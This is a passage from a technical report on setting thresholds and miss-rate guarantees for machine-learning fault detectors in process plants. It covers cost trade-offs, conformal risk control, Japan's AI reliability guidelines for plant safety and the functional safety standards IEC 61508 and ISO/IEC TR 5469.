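| Source-Only | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MMD-Only | 52% | 96% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DANN | 73% | 92% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| DANN+MMD | 74% | 92% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| ADANN | 71% | 99.97% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Alarm on every window | 100% | 67% | 0.50 | 0.05 |

ADANN had the highest F1 score and has the lowest expected cost when a miss and a false alarm cost the same. DANN+MMD has a lower expected cost than ADANN once a miss costs about twice as much as a false alarm (κ below 0.52), and DANN does once a miss costs about three times as much (κ below 0.34). For most safety alarms the ratio is much higher, so on these figures a buyer who chose the model with the best F1 score would choose the wrong one.

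The last row weakens that conclusion. At any cost ratio above about 1.7, raising an alarm on every window costs less than using any of the five models. This happens because most of the test windows were faulty and every model used a threshold of 0.5. A fair comparison at a cost ratio of 10 would first lower each model's threshold to the value that minimizes its cost, and the ranking might change again.

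The crossover points also depend on the base rate. If one window in 10,000 were faulty, there would be about 20,000 times as many normal windows per faulty one as in the test. With each model's recall and false-alarm rate unchanged, DANN+MMD would beat ADANN only if a miss cost more than about 39,000 times as much as a false alarm, and DANN would do so only above about 59,000 times. For a rare fault, ADANN's near-perfect precision may therefore be worth its slightly lower recall, even when a miss costs far more than a false alarm.

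Wang and colleagues call their cost analysis illustrative. Real costs depend on when the first alarm comes and on whether repeated alarms during one fault add anything, but their formula assigns a cost to each window separately. All the faulty test windows came from one fault in one bearing, and every model flagged about half of them or more, so none missed the fault entirely. The calculation also uses averages over five training runs, which leaves out the variation between runs.

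They also point out that their method, ADANN, cannot control misses on the second bearing, because it has no fault data from that bearing and its extra penalty acts only on false alarms. In a separate test with the bearings' roles reversed and artificial vibration added, the other four models raised alarms on nearly every window. ADANN flagged more than 91% of faulty windows on average, but more than half of its alarms were false. A threshold chosen on clean data may therefore need adjusting when the machine's surroundings change.

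The choice of model also depends on how many faults have been recorded. Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors on artificial data with different numbers of faulty training examples. With fewer than 20, the best methods ignored fault labels and flagged records far from their neighbours. Methods that learn from labelled faults improved greatly at around 30 to 50 examples. Adding more normal records usually made little difference, so a plant with years of uneventful data may still have too few faults to train a model that depends on fault labels.

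### Capping the miss rate instead

A plant can avoid estimating costs by setting a cap on the miss rate and then choosing the detector and threshold with the fewest false alarms under that cap. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification. According to *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of the field, the cost-based approach needs known costs and gives no explicit guarantee that an error rate will stay below a chosen level.

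Setting the threshold so that the detector misses 5% of recorded faults does not guarantee that it will miss only 5% of future ones. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a test of this kind of adjustment on 1,000 simulated data sets. The true error rate exceeded the intended limit in about half of them.

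Their remedy is to hold back n recorded faults from training and choose the threshold from the scores of those faults. The most cautious choice is the lowest of the n scores. The true miss rate at that threshold can exceed a cap α only if all n faults happened to score above the lowest-scoring share α of all possible faults. The chance of this is (1 − α)^n. To keep it below δ, the plant needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

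For 95% confidence, this means 29 faults for a cap of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. The plant in the worked example would take 67 years to record 59 faults. Its operators would need records from many similar plants or from a simulator, and would have to show that the faults in those records resemble the plant's own.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer faults. For misses, their method chooses a threshold at which

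$$\frac{\text{held-back faults missed} + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha$$

If the detector misses none of the recorded faults, 19 faults are enough to cap the miss rate at 5%, and 99 are enough to cap it at 1%. But each cap applies to the average miss rate over all the sets of faults a plant might have recorded. If many plants each set the threshold at the lowest score of 19 faults, their average miss rate would be at most 5%, but about 38% of them could have a miss rate above 5%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) similarly warns that an average guarantee can fail in a single deployment. A plant that wants confidence in its own detector should use the stricter method.

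Both guarantees assume that future faults resemble the recorded ones. Tong and colleagues require independent faults from one unchanging distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues require exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the records carries no information. Ten alarms from one shutdown are not independent faults, and a new raw material can invalidate either guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the method to changed conditions by giving more weight to records that resemble the new conditions, but a plant must have such records and know how conditions have changed.

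Conformal risk control also requires an error measure that never rises as the threshold falls. The miss rate meets this requirement, but total cost can rise because a lower threshold adds false alarms while it removes misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the standard method can fail badly for measures that don't meet the requirement.

### What a cap costs in false alarms

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied a conformal cap to two public models that detect fire and smoke in camera images. He randomly split 4,306 test images in half 200 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The table gives the average results when the alarm depends only on the most confident detection in an image.

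| Threshold | YOLOv8n: missed | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: missed | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 10% cap | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 5% cap | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% cap | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

At the same threshold of 0.5, one model missed twice as many images as the other. The caps held on average, but at the strictest cap, 1%, false alarms ranged from 6.7% to 21.9% of images without fire or smoke across all the scoring rules that Sandireddy tried. At the low end of that range, a camera that checked one image a minute would give about 96 false alarms a day.

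An overall cap on the miss rate can also hide a high miss rate for one kind of hazard. At the 5% cap, the models missed more than 8% of images that showed only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire. They missed fewer of the images with both fire and smoke, which brought the average down. A detector could even miss every fault of a type that makes up 5% of all faults and still meet a 5% cap, provided it caught all the others.

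A separate cap for each fault type would solve this problem but would need enough examples of each. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026), a study with the tyre maker Michelin, proposes a compromise that caps a weighted average of the groups' miss rates and gives rare groups more weight. The extra weight makes it harder for a detector to meet the cap while neglecting a rare group, but it does not guarantee a low miss rate for each group.

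Buyers should also check which error a guarantee covers. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) offers a "risk guarantee", but its theorem limits only the chance of a false alarm, not the chance of a miss. A limit on false alarms is much easier to provide because it needs only records of normal operation, while a limit on misses needs records of faults.

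### Pricing deaths and uncertain costs

Many people object to a calculation that puts a price on a death. The calculation may also be unfair, because the company saves money from fewer false alarms while workers and neighbours bear the risk of a miss. A low average cost does not make that exchange acceptable to them.

Engineers who decline to put a price on a miss still weigh it against false alarms when they set a threshold. In the worked example, setting the threshold at 2.27 treats a miss as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms. A cap on misses also implies a ratio. A 5% cap gives 2.1 false alarms a day and would be the best choice only if a miss were as bad as about 15,000 false alarms. A 1% cap gives 6 a day and implies a ratio of about 120,000. Asking "how many false alarms would we accept to prevent one miss?" expresses the ratio without using money and lets workers, neighbours and regulators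 challenge the answer.

The fairness objection still justifies a limit on missed faults that cost savings cannot override. A plant can derive this limit from the accident frequency it must not exceed. In the earlier example of one hazard, the alarm layer could fail at most 1 time in 10 if accidents were to stay at one in 10,000 years. If the sensor, display, operator and valve together fail 1 time in 20, the detector may miss at most about 5% of faults. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the lowest-cost threshold would miss 23%, so the plant should apply the 5% limit instead. At a ratio of 100,000, the lowest-cost threshold misses only 1.2%, and the plant should use that threshold.

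Cost estimates are always uncertain, but a rough figure is often good enough. If the true cost ratio in the worked example is 10,000, using 5,000 raises the expected cost by about 8%, while using 1,000 or 100,000 raises it by about 82%. Engineers therefore need to get the order of magnitude right, but they don't need to settle whether a miss costs £8 million or £12 million.

If they cannot agree even on the order of magnitude, the rule should use the average cost of a miss, because expected cost rises in proportion to it. If cost ratios of 1,000 and 100,000 are equally likely, for example, the average is 50,500. Uncertainty about how bad an accident could be therefore lowers the threshold. But the most pessimistic estimate dominates the average, so someone should have to justify it.

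### When false alarms change how operators respond

The cost rule treats each false alarm as a separate expense, such as half an hour of an operator's time. But *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that frequent false alarms also erode operators' trust. The hundredth false alarm in a month may therefore cost more than the first.

To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose operators using the detector in the worked example act on 90% of true alarms when there are 0.28 false alarms a day, 80% when there are 1.6, and 50% when there are 5.6. These response rates are invented.

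| Cost ratio used to set the threshold | Faults flagged | True alarms acted on | Faults handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77% | 90% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 80% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 50% | 49% |

Even if a miss is as harmful as 100,000 false alarms, the threshold for that ratio is the worst of the three, because it leaves half the faults unhandled. The plant would do better with the middle threshold. A fixed penalty per false alarm can't represent this effect properly, because the harm from each one depends on the total number.

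The experiments with students and the study of air traffic controllers gave mixed evidence on how strongly operators react, so a plant should measure its own response rates in simulator exercises at two or three alarm rates. Until then, a false-alarm budget gives some protection. If no threshold meets both the budget and the cap on misses, the plant needs better information about the fault.

### Adding a sensor or a second detector

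A second sensor can provide that information. In the worked example with a cost ratio of 1,000, the added sensor's scores behave like those of the first but have independent random errors. Averaging the two scores leaves the difference between faulty and normal hours at three units but reduces the random variation by about 30%. The table compares this with lowering the original detector's threshold until it misses as few faults as the two sensors together. The yearly cost includes misses and false alarms, in units of one false alarm.

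| Option | Faults missed | False alarms a day | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, cheapest threshold | 23% | 0.28 | 305 |
| One sensor, lower threshold | 5.7% | 1.9 | 730 |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 5.7% | 0.09 | 84 |
| Two sensors, strongly related errors | 20% | 0.25 | 264 |

For the same miss rate, the lower threshold gives 20 times as many false alarms as adding a second, independent sensor. The sensor saves the equivalent of about 220 false alarms a year, so it is worth buying if installing and maintaining it costs less than those false alarms would. If the two sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, for example because both react to the same vibration, the saving falls to about 40 false alarms a year.

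Methods that check one sensor against its neighbours are less reliable when neighbouring sensors fail together. Tematelewo found that four existing methods worked well when rain gauges became blocked independently but had difficulty when a whole cluster was blocked, as might happen in a dust storm. Two methods he designed to assess all the gauges together did better. In a plant, a sensor is more likely to fail independently if it measures a different quantity or has its own power supply and connection.

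A second detector can also check the alarms of the first. With the low threshold for a cost ratio of 100,000, the first detector misses 1.2% of faults and gives 5.6 false alarms a day. If an independent check, such as a gas sensor or a camera, then rejects 95% of the false alarms and passes 98% of the true ones, operators would see 0.28 false alarms a day and the combined system would miss 3% of faults. The original detector at a cost ratio of 1,000 gives the same number of false alarms but misses 23% of faults.

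The scores of missed faults can help engineers decide between a lower threshold and new equipment. If most missed faults scored just below the threshold, lowering it may be enough, and there is no installation cost. If they scored no higher than normal operation, the detector can't usefully distinguish them from it. In Sandireddy's tests, the worst misses were fires that scored 0.00 because the model found nothing in the image. Only a threshold of zero would have caught them, and it would have raised an alarm on every other image too.

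## Japan's reliability guidelines for AI in petroleum and chemical facilities

Once a plant has decided how many faults it can accept missing, it has to turn that decision into requirements that a software supplier can meet. Japan has an official procedure for this in the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which cover learned models in refineries and chemical plants, including fault detectors. The guidelines come from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, a joint council of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. One plant owner had told the Council that, without a proper assessment of reliability, it would leave only non-critical equipment to AI, though such equipment might not need inspecting at all.

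The first edition of the plant guidelines appeared in November 2020. The second, from March 2021, explains how the procedure fits with conventional hazard studies and adds seven recorded examples, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*. No third edition seems to have followed. The plant guidelines build on the first edition of a general guideline from AIST, a national research institute. AIST has since revised that guideline and published its third edition, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), in August of that year. The plant guidelines are not binding. The Agency sent them to fire authorities as advice in *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), the notice that accompanied the revision.

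### From a plant's aim to a requirement on the model

The procedure has three stages. The plant first states what the whole system should achieve for its users, which the Council calls "quality in use". It then works out the requirements for the model's output ("external quality"), and finally how engineers must build and maintain the model ("internal quality"). Requirements in the first two stages concern either harm to people and property ("risk avoidance") or productivity ("performance").

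One of the Council's model cases is a detector that gives early warning of a fault, between 20 minutes and a few days ahead.

| The plant's aim | Requirement on the model | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Detect coming faults in varied conditions | Make the miss rate as low as possible | Risk avoidance |
| Identify the fault's location, severity and related readings | Make errors about these as rare as possible | Risk avoidance |
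| Warn early enough to prevent an accident | Detect the fault by a set time | Risk avoidance |
| Avoid taking up too much of the operators' time | Keep false alarms below a set level | Performance |

A late alarm therefore rightly counts as a safety failure. But the guidelines set a numerical limit for false alarms but not for misses. The Council explains that plants have too few recorded faults to test a miss rate. It expects the model to catch at least the recorded faults and some obvious simulated ones.

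This wording lets a supplier meet both requirements by fixing the false-alarm rate and then missing as few faults as that rate allows. In the worked example in the previous section, a detector limited to two false alarms a week misses 23% of faults. No other threshold within that limit would give a lower miss rate, so 23% would count as "as low as possible". A plant that needs a miss rate below 5% has to write that number into the contract.

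Classifying false alarms under performance also understates their effect on safety. The Council objects to too many of them because they stop the plant and take time to check, but they can also lead operators to dismiss a real fault.

### Severity, human correction and the required level

For risk avoidance, the Council sets an AI Safety Level (AISL) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. A table assigns the level based on the worst harm a wrong output could cause and how far a person can correct that output. For cells marked "SIL", this simple method is not enough, and engineers must do a full SIL assessment of the safety-related systems.

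| Worst harm from an error | Model's output takes effect directly | A person checks the model's judgement | Model only adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | SIL | SIL | SIL |
| Injury needing medical care, or direct damage of ¥10 million or more | SIL | SIL | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or smaller direct damage | SIL | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| As above, but people could easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
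| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If injury and damage fall in different rows, the more severe row applies. The table assumes that dangerous situations are common, regardless of how often they actually arise, so a hazard that occurs once a century gets the same level as one that occurs every month. This simplification is cautious, and it means the plant doesn't have to make a frequency estimate that would often be little better than a guess.

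Engineers may go straight to the table if the plant's equipment falls outside the functional safety standards, if a conventional hazard study has already confirmed that the plant is safe, or if independent systems of proven reliability keep it safe whatever the model does. Otherwise they begin with the SIL assessment.

That assessment determines how much of the safety function falls to the model. If the result is SIL 2 or higher, the plant has to redesign the system, because the Council forbids giving a machine-learning component such a function. The Council considers the risk too high in light of international discussions as of March 2021, and expects to revisit the rule as those discussions develop. If the result is SIL 1, the model gets AISL 1. That rating doesn't make the model a SIL 1 device, since it must still conform to the international standard.

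If the assessment assigns the model no SIL, its level comes from the table, and a cell marked "SIL" becomes 0.2. A model whose error could contribute to a death can therefore get the same level as one whose error could cause a scratch. That is reasonable if other safeguards control the risk, but it depends on the assessment having judged those safeguards correctly.

### Two kinds of safeguard around the model

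A plant can also lower the level by adding an "external safety mechanism". This is conventional software or hardware that monitors the model's output and limits or overrides it, for example with a fixed rule. It lowers the level by one step, such as from 0.2 to 0.1, if engineers designed it based on a SIL assessment and it runs all the time. The reduction does not apply to the cells marked "SIL".

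An independent safety system, such as an automatic shutdown triggered by plant conditions rather than the model's output, can move the case to a less severe row. Suppose an operator checks the judgements of a learned overfill detector, which could miss a spill that would injure people. The case falls in the second row and needs a SIL assessment. If a proven shutdown system would stop the flow after a small spill, the remaining harm might be ¥3 million of lost product, which gives a level of 0.2. A fixed high-level rule that overrides the detector could then reduce this to 0.1.

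If the shutdown fails 1 time in 100, the large spill is still possible. The layer of protection analysis described earlier keeps the large spill's full severity and multiplies its frequency by 0.01, while the Council's table replaces it with the small spill. This difference matters most when the learned detector takes the place of an older alarm, because accidents can then become several times more frequent while the case stays in the same row of the table. The plant therefore needs to calculate the accident frequency separately.

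The Council allows no reduction for adding a second learned model because, in its view, it is currently difficult to show that several learned components make a system more reliable. It also treats a group of models that vote on one answer as a single component. This position is consistent with the evidence that detectors trained on the same data can miss the same events.

### A miss gives the operator nothing to check

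A plant gets credit in the table's columns for having a person who can correct the model. This works well for false alarms, because the operator receives an alert and can compare it with other readings. After a miss, the operator receives no alert and can correct the error only by finding the fault some other way.

The Council places its early-warning case in the middle column because the operator checks the model's judgement together with the usual sensor data. This placement is justified only if operators keep studying those data when the model raises no alarm. In the Council's example, operators read the instruments several times a day before the system is installed and judge from experience whether trouble is coming. If the plant cuts back on those readings because the model seems to make them unnecessary, it loses the human check that justified the placement.

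In one recorded example of this problem, Mitsubishi Chemical and the electronics company NEC developed a model that rates corrosion in photographs of pipes where they rest on supporting beams. The ratings are A (needs action), B (needs watching) and C (no problem). Inspectors still patrol the pipes, so they may find corrosion that the model has rated C. According to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), the companies have considered a future in which nobody confirms the C ratings. Those ratings would then take effect directly, which would place them in the left-hand column. For an error that could cause only minor damage, the requirement would rise from 0.2 to a full SIL assessment, although the model had not changed.

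Any plant could apply the same test to a detector by asking, for each kind of missed alarm, who would find the fault, from which instrument, and how soon. If nobody would find it before the shutdown system acts, the case belongs in the left-hand column.

### Early fault detection at Seibu Oil

The engineering company Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil recorded an assessment of a system that detects faults in equipment, instruments and the process as a whole. Operators had struggled to identify the cause of alarms and depended on experienced colleagues to interpret them. Existing diagnostic tools usually detected problems only after a failure had begun, and gave some false detections.

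The model learns to predict a chosen sensor's reading from other data, including pressure, temperature, flow, vibration and valve position. A large gap between the predicted and measured values can indicate a fault. The system reports signs of trouble and where in the process they come from. An operator decides whether to change how the plant is running or send someone to check and repair the equipment. The conventional alarm and shutdown systems work independently of the model.

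Chiyoda and Seibu set four requirements for the model. One, under risk avoidance, is to minimise the cases in which it classifies a fault as normal. The other three, under performance, are to keep false alarms below a threshold, identify causes with a minimum accuracy, and report faults before a set time. The Council's summary gives no AISL for the system and no figures for these limits.

The operator's role suggests the middle column. The level would be 0 if the independent systems rule out injury and significant damage, and 0.2 if minor harm remained possible. Anything worse would call for a SIL assessment. The companies also list less frequent operator patrols among the benefits. Fewer patrols save work but give operators fewer chances to find a fault that the model has missed.

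Chiyoda and Seibu treated the time limit as a matter of performance, while the Council put it under risk avoidance in its own model case. Either can be right, because a late warning can lead to lost production if there is no time to plan a repair, or endanger people if there is no time to prevent a leak. The procedure lets the plant choose, even though the choice can change how strictly engineers must build the model.

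The Council's own illustration tentatively gives the early-warning case an AISL of 0.1, which does not follow from the table. The middle column contains no 0.1, and the Council assumes that this system has no external safety mechanism that would lower the level from 0.2. A reader who copied the illustration would set too low a level for any system that could cause even minor harm.

### Corrosion and the direction of an error

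The engineering company JGC assessed a model that predicts how fast pipes corrode. The Japanese original of the summary, *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), lists the model's inputs as process data such as flow, temperature and acidity, and its training data include measured wall thicknesses. The existing corrosion formula serves as the external safety mechanism.

A miss here is a prediction that errs in the dangerous direction. Suppose a pipe wall can lose 3 millimetres before the pipe needs replacing and is losing 0.5 millimetres a year, so the pipe has six years left. If a model predicts 0.3 millimetres a year, the pipe would stay in service for ten years, four years too long. If it predicts 0.7, the pipe would be replaced after a little more than four years. Both predictions are wrong by 0.2 millimetres a year, so they count equally in the average absolute error.

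JGC therefore put overestimates of wall thickness under risk avoidance, where the model must minimise them, and underestimates under performance, with a set limit. Unlike Chiyoda and Seibu, it also put the warning deadline under risk avoidance. The published summary has a blank circle in place of the number of hours for that deadline.

### Why normal operation needs the fuller data

The levels determine how strictly engineers must build the model. An AISL of 0.1 requires the first of three internal quality levels, 0.2 requires the second and 1 requires the third. For performance, a best-effort target requires the first level and a mandatory target requires the second. The stricter of the two requirements applies to the whole model.

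Internal quality has eight parts, which cover the design of the data set, the data themselves, the trained model, and its operation. For the early-warning case, the Council requires training data that thoroughly cover normal operation, but not data from every kind of fault, because the model learns what normal operation looks like and flags whatever falls outside it.

Normal states are also much easier to list than faults. A hypothetical plant with 500 instruments, each of which can stick, drift or jump, has 1,500 possible single faults and more than a million possible pairs of faults, most of which will never occur. Four seasons, three production loads, five raw materials, and day or night make only 120 normal states, and engineers can check whether they have data for each.

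A gap in the normal data causes false alarms, and the Council warns that it may also make the model worse at detecting faults in the missing state. If a plant has no winter data, for example, engineers may raise the threshold every December to stop the false alarms, and the detector will then miss faults until spring. Adding the winter data also has a drawback, because it widens what the model accepts as normal, as the tests with several products on one simulator showed.

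The Council also wants an expert to confirm that the "normal" data are normal, which would have been hard at Buncefield, where gauge faults went unlogged.

Test data, however, must include faults, because a detector's misses show up only when there is a fault to detect. The Council expects both recorded and simulated faults. Engineers should have checked the accuracy of the simulator. If the plant will tolerate some errors in the test, it must set and record the criteria beforehand. This rules out choosing a threshold after looking at the test results, as happened with the ammonia-plant model.

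Engineers must also balance two conflicting aims when choosing training data. The data should reflect how often each situation occurs, which improves average results. But it should also contain enough examples of rare and risky situations, which means including them more often than they occur.

### Drift, retraining and changes to the plant

A detector can pass its tests and later get worse without any change to its software. The Council requires the plant to decide in advance how often to update the model, or what would trigger an update. The plant must also decide how to test a new version and the criteria for accepting it. The model cases give more specific instructions.

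| Change | What the Council expects |
|---|---|
| Equipment ages | Base the timing of accuracy checks and retuning on how hard the equipment works |
| Staff carry out a large repair | Check accuracy and retune the model each time |
| A different type of equipment is installed | Consider retraining or switching to another model |
| Neighbouring equipment is altered or removed | Look for effects on the surroundings, such as sunlight and wind |
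| Equipment is running in after maintenance | Leave this period out of the training data |

Gradual drift is harder to notice than a repair, especially if it makes the detector raise fewer alarms. In the earlier worked example, hourly scores centred on 0 in normal operation and 3 during a fault, and the threshold was 2.27. If a slow change in a sensor lowers every score by 0.5, false alarms fall from about two a week to one a fortnight, which operators would probably welcome, but the miss rate rises from 23% to 41%.

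A plant could check for this drift by counting false alarms. Without drift, it would expect about eight in 30 days, with only about a 1% chance of two or fewer. With drift, that chance rises to about two in three. Tracking the average score would reveal the drift much sooner. If hourly scores vary independently, their average over three days has a standard error of about 0.12, so a shift of 0.5 would stand out. Real scores from neighbouring hours tend to be similar, so the check would take longer, but probably still less than a month.

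Neither check can show that the detector still recognises faults. A repair might alter how a leak appears in the readings without changing the normal scores. The plant therefore also needs to replay known faults on current data, as described for Buncefield.

A model can also indicate when current operation lies outside the range of its training data. The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks set this as a requirement for a model that controls a plant directly. Their recorded example also limits how often the model may wrongly report that operation is within that range. A fault detector could give the same warning, and the plant could then return to its older alarms and more frequent rounds until engineers had retrained the model.

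Retraining can teach the model to treat a developing failure as normal. The acceptance criteria that the Council demands help reduce this risk, because a plant can use them to require an explanation for every change in the scores and a named person's approval of the new version.

The guidelines do not cover management of change, the wider process of approving changes at a plant. The Council says that a plant must manage any changes to equipment, organisation or procedures that result from introducing a model, but does not say how. A plant could add a question to its existing modification form asking which models use data from the equipment being changed. Otherwise, a maintenance team that moves a temperature sensor would have no reason to tell the people who look after the detector.

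### What the plant and supplier decide for themselves

The guidelines' greatest practical benefit may be that they make a plant write down its reasoning. A manager who wants to remove a conventional alarm has to state what harm a miss could do and who would correct it. The Council explicitly limits the guidelines to errors by the learned component, leaving out hardware failures, other software, cyber security and operating procedures.

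The plant and its supplier agree on the most important numbers between themselves. The Council suggests the SIL 1 range as a possible reference for dangerous errors and otherwise leaves numerical targets to be set from trial results. A supplier can also meet an internal-quality requirement by explaining why it does not apply. Two plants could therefore follow every step for the same detector and accept very different miss rates, such as 2% and 20%.

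An outside review may not close this gap. Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE, 2022) proposed a way to evaluate AI for industrial safety. Applicants whose technology has no field results yet would check themselves with the Council's record form. For more developed systems, NITE would look at the error rate on field data. It would generally not examine the performance of commercial AI software, which it regards as the manufacturer's responsibility.

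The table may also not suit other industries. Its scale begins with scratches and a few million yen of damage, which would be of little use for a reactor. In September 2024, researchers from industry and the University of Tokyo presented a draft version for nuclear power at a meeting listed in the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Machine Learning 1* (2024). Kashimata, Kono and colleagues compared the quality that petrochemical and nuclear plants require in *Considerations and use cases for AI/ML applications in nuclear power plants*. In *Views on Risk Avoidance of AI/ML*, Kawai, Onodera and colleagues built on the plant guidelines but developed a separate, simple method for rating risk avoidance.

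### Automatic permission at the petrol pump

Japan has gone further towards outside testing at self-service filling stations. Since these stations became legal in 1998, a qualified person has had to permit and watch each customer's refuelling. Staff shortages, especially in rural areas, led oil companies to develop camera systems that could take over part of this work. The Petroleum Association of Japan's (石油連盟) *セルフ給油所における条件付自動制御装置を使用する監視システムの実装に係る業界ガイドライン* sets out the rules for these systems and the reasoning behind the tests. The association used the plant guidelines as one of its models.

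In the first stage, the system only informs a member of staff, who looks at the live picture and presses the button. In the second stage, which new regulations of February 2026 made possible, the system can permit refuelling by itself, but only within conditions its manufacturer sets for matters such as light, weather and objects that block the camera. The system follows the car's position and the nozzle's movements, and looks for flames, fire, portable fuel cans and extra people near the pump.

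If the system detects a risk or cannot recognise normal refuelling, it must alert staff with a sound and an on-screen message so that they can take over. If nobody takes over promptly, it must stop the fuel. It must also stop the fuel at once if it detects a fire, a portable can near the pump, or a customer squeezing the lever while the nozzle is outside the tank.

The Hazardous Materials Safety Techniques Association (KHK) began testing these systems on 1 April 2026. Manufacturers first inspect their own system against a checklist of the legal requirements and submit the results. In one group of test scenarios, testers make conditions harder for the camera, at or beyond the edge of the permitted range. The system should stop judging and call for staff, and must not permit refuelling by mistake. In the other group, a customer does something dangerous, and the system should either refuse permission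 and call for staff or cut off the fuel, depending on the act.

The Association drew up the original scenarios from the risks it foresaw at self-service stations. In fiscal 2022, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency led a trial at working stations to check whether the scenarios were valid for the first-stage systems. A second trial in fiscal 2024 assessed the safety of systems that automatically permit refuelling.

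These criteria concern what the system does in a defined situation, which makes them easier to enforce than a miss rate "as low as possible". They also suit a petrol pump, which stays off until the system has recognised a safe situation, so no fuel flows if the camera detects nothing. A plant process, by contrast, keeps running unless the detector raises an alarm. Stopping a pump by mistake delays a customer by a minute or two, while stopping a refinery is expensive and can itself be hazardous. Once fuel is flowing, however, the pump also keeps running if the system misses a flame.

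Plants could still adopt the rule for unanswered alerts, so that an alarm nobody acknowledges within a set time triggers a safe action, such as stopping a transfer. Enbridge's ten-minute rule had a similar purpose but relied on controllers to apply it.

The filling-station rules do not require a system to detect that it has broken down or left its permitted conditions if staff can always tell when this happens. But an attendant serving customers indoors might not notice that a camera had stopped working, a weakness that recalls the 2003 blackout.

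## International functional safety standards and the testing needed to prove a low miss rate

Japan's guidelines leave plants and suppliers to agree on an acceptable miss rate. International standards set numerical limits on how often a safety function may fail, but their methods suit hardware that wears out and software that follows written rules, not learned detectors. A plant that wants to count such a detector towards its required risk reduction has to show by testing how rarely it misses, and this can take more real events than the plant will ever have.

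### What IEC 61508 asks of safety software

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Both distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs when a part breaks at an unpredictable time. Engineers can estimate how often this happens and add a backup. A systematic failure has a fixed cause, such as a design mistake, and recurs until somebody changes the design or the procedures. Software failures are systematic, so IEC 61508 relies mainly on a disciplined development process to prevent and remove mistakes.

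Developers first analyse the hazards and write down what the software must do about each one. They then trace every requirement into the design and back, and test it. For the fuel tank described at the start, the requirement might be to close the inlet valve when the level reaches 19.92 metres. A reviewer can find the line of code that does this, and a tester can try levels just above and just below the limit.

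A learned detector has no such line, because training examples take the place of a written specification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC discuss this in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). They give the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian on a road, whose designers would struggle to list in advance every form a pedestrian might take, such as a person in a wheelchair. "Detect every leak" is just as hard to specify. Developers also cannot test a model's defences against different hazards separately, because adding training examples of leaks may also change its response to overheating.

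A complete specification would often make the model unnecessary, because engineers could program the rule directly. The safety consultancy Adelard makes this point in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). British nuclear sites justify safety software with evidence of good development practice and an independent assessment of the finished software. Adelard considers both weaker for a learned model, because good practice is still changing quickly and assessors can often do little with the trained model except feed it inputs and look at the outputs.

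Systematic errors also mean that a second copy of the same model adds almost no protection. Given the same readings, two copies of a model that misses 10% of leaks will miss the same 10%. ISO and IEC suggest varying the development teams, training data, sensors and type of model between detectors.

A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still have a miss rate, because the events it has to detect occur at random. Suppose a detector catches every leak except those that begin during a start-up. If 5% of leaks begin then, it misses 5%. If the plant changes to daily start-ups and that share rises to 30%, the miss rate also rises to 30%, even though the model is the same. A supplier's miss rate from one plant may therefore be wrong for another.

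### How TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives an example classification based on how engineers use the AI and how well they can check it. The plant examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A model that triggers a shutdown |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, unable to make decisions automatically | A model that diagnoses faults in the shutdown system's sensors |
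| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A model that generates shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function that cannot decide automatically | A model that helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An early-warning detector that reduces demands on the shutdown system |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that forecasts energy use on a separate network |

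Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards cover Class II technology only partly, but additional methods can fill the gaps. For Class III technology, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published the report. One detector can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

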